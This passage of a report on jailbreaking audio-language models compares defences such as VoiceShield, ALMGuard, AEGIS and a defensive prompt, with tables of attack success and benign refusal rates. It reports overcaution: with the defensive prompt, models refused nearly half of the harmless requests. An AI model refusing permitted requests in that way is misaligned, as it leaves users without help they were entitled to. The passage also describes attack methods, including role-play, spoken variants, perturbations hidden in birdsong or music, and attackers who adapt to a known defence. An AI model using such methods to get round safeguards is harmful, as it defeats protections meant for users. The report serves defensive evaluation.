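| SARSteer | 4.43% | 6.13% | 26.91% | +41.6 |
| Yang, Qu and colleagues' training | 11.61% | 26.32% | 38.71% | +11.3 |
| AEGIS | 0.80% | 0.80% | 0.00% | +5.3 |

ALMGuard made no improvement on any collection, and SARSteer made the model refuse far more harmless requests, the problem it was designed to prevent. Liao and colleagues had an interest in their own method doing well, and they used different attacks from ALMGuard's developers. Even so, the gap suggests that a defence's results on one set of attacks are a poor guide to its results on another.

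Transcribing the recording first worked well as a defence on SACRED-Bench but badly on JALMBench. A perturbation made for an end-to-end model would also have to survive transcription. The quiz reader's birdsong, for example, would probably be transcribed as an empty line or a "thank you". But the model would lose tone and background sound.

### A comparison on ten models

*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* compares two defences on ten open models. One is a written instruction to answer harmless requests normally, including those on sensitive topics, and to refuse requests for harmful guidance. The other is VoiceShield, a Whisper-based guard model that checks each recording before the audio-language model receives it.

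The researchers converted 100 harmful and 100 harmless written requests into speech. They rewrote the harmful ones as an open demand to comply, as a role-play, or surrounded by unrelated tasks. They also made 20 spoken versions of each request with different languages, accents, emotions and speaking rates, and 20 edited versions with changes such as speed, pitch, noise and echo. In each of these two sets, an attack counted as successful if any of the 20 versions succeeded. The table shows the averages for the ten models.

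| Attack | No defence | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Open demand to comply | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Role-play | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Unrelated tasks around the request | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| 20 spoken versions | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| 20 edited versions | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| Average | 24.5% | 16.5% | 6.4% |
| Benign refusal rate | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

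The defensive prompt stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that had succeeded without it, but the models then refused nearly half of the harmless requests, even though the prompt included an instruction to answer those normally. VoiceShield caused fewer such refusals and blocked almost all the openly harmful requests, but it did little against the 20 spoken versions.

The harmless requests include sensitive subjects, such as a story in which a character uses heroin, so the 46.1% doesn't mean that the models would refuse half of everyday questions. The increase in refusals also varied widely between models. With the defensive prompt, Voxtral-Small's refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 1% to 51%, while MiDashengLM's rose from 5% to 14%. The prompt sometimes made attacks more successful, too. On the smaller MOSS-Audio model, the success rate of the 20 spoken versions rose from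 12% to 22%.

None of these attacks hides the request from a listener. The edited versions come closest to sped-up speech, but they were at most 1.25 times as fast as the original, and the researchers replaced any set in which Whisper got more than a quarter of the words wrong. Some contained added noise, but none used a computed perturbation, music or birdsong as a carrier. Surrounding the request with unrelated tasks hides it a little, though the speaker still says it plainly. The comparison is therefore better evidence of the defences' drawbacks than of how well they would stop concealed attacks. Kang and colleagues point out that reading written requests aloud doesn't test whether a guard can detect anything a transcript would miss.

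### Attackers who prepare for the defence

An attacker who knows about a defence can compute the perturbation with that defence in place. Chen and colleagues similarly allowed for the echoes of many different rooms, and their perturbations then worked much more often through a loudspeaker. An attacker could try the same with MP3 compression, random noise or a known safety reminder.

Jin and colleagues report that ALMGuard remains effective against attackers who adapt to it. Neither the AEGIS tests nor the ten-model comparison included such attackers. Djanibekov and colleagues argue that SPIRIT should also stop weaker attackers than the ones they tested, who had full access to the model. But they computed their attacks against the undefended model, so the attacks did not take the defence into account.

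If the newspaper keeps its reminder secret, the quiz reader has to guess its wording, and her perturbation may fail if she guesses badly. A gate like the one in AEGIS would make her task harder even if she knew how it worked, because the perturbation would have to both get the answer from the model and keep the risk score low.

A defence that refuses too readily may benefit the weak adversary, who wants the user to get no help. He can achieve this with any sound that sets off the guard, even one with no rude words. Discarding his sound and answering the question would serve the user better than refusing.

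### Delay and background sound

VoiceShield took 0.136 seconds per recording, well within the two seconds that Chen and colleagues think users will tolerate. It can save time when it blocks a request, because the model then doesn't run. The defensive prompt shortened the wait partly by making answers shorter. But with this prompt, only 2 of the 200 requests got an answer from all ten models, compared with 23 without a defence.

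The delay could be longer with other methods. SPIRIT needs three times the usual computation, plus time to remove noise. Kang and colleagues warn that using a large audio-language model as the guard can be expensive, and that its judgements may change with the wording of its instructions. ALMGuard only adds a ready-made pattern, and its developers report a negligible delay.

The ten-model comparison didn't test how often the defences would refuse the many ordinary users who talk with a radio on or traffic outside. Its harmless requests were synthetic voices without real background noise. A guard that treated music as suspicious would refuse people calling from a café with music playing. Removing the music first would leave the model unable to name a song for a user who asked. When Djanibekov and colleagues removed noise from every recording, Qwen2-Audio's usefulness score fell from 6.77 to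 6.28 in a test that included questions about sounds.

The newspaper has an easier choice, because its quiz needs only speech. It could use a voice activity detector to pass on only the speech. This should remove birdsong and music, whether a reader uploads them or a bystander plays them after someone else's question. But a perturbation might still fool the detector, since one of Gupta and colleagues' recordings was labelled "speech" although nobody was speaking. Harmless speech and sped-up speech would get through, and so would any music playing while a reader spoke.
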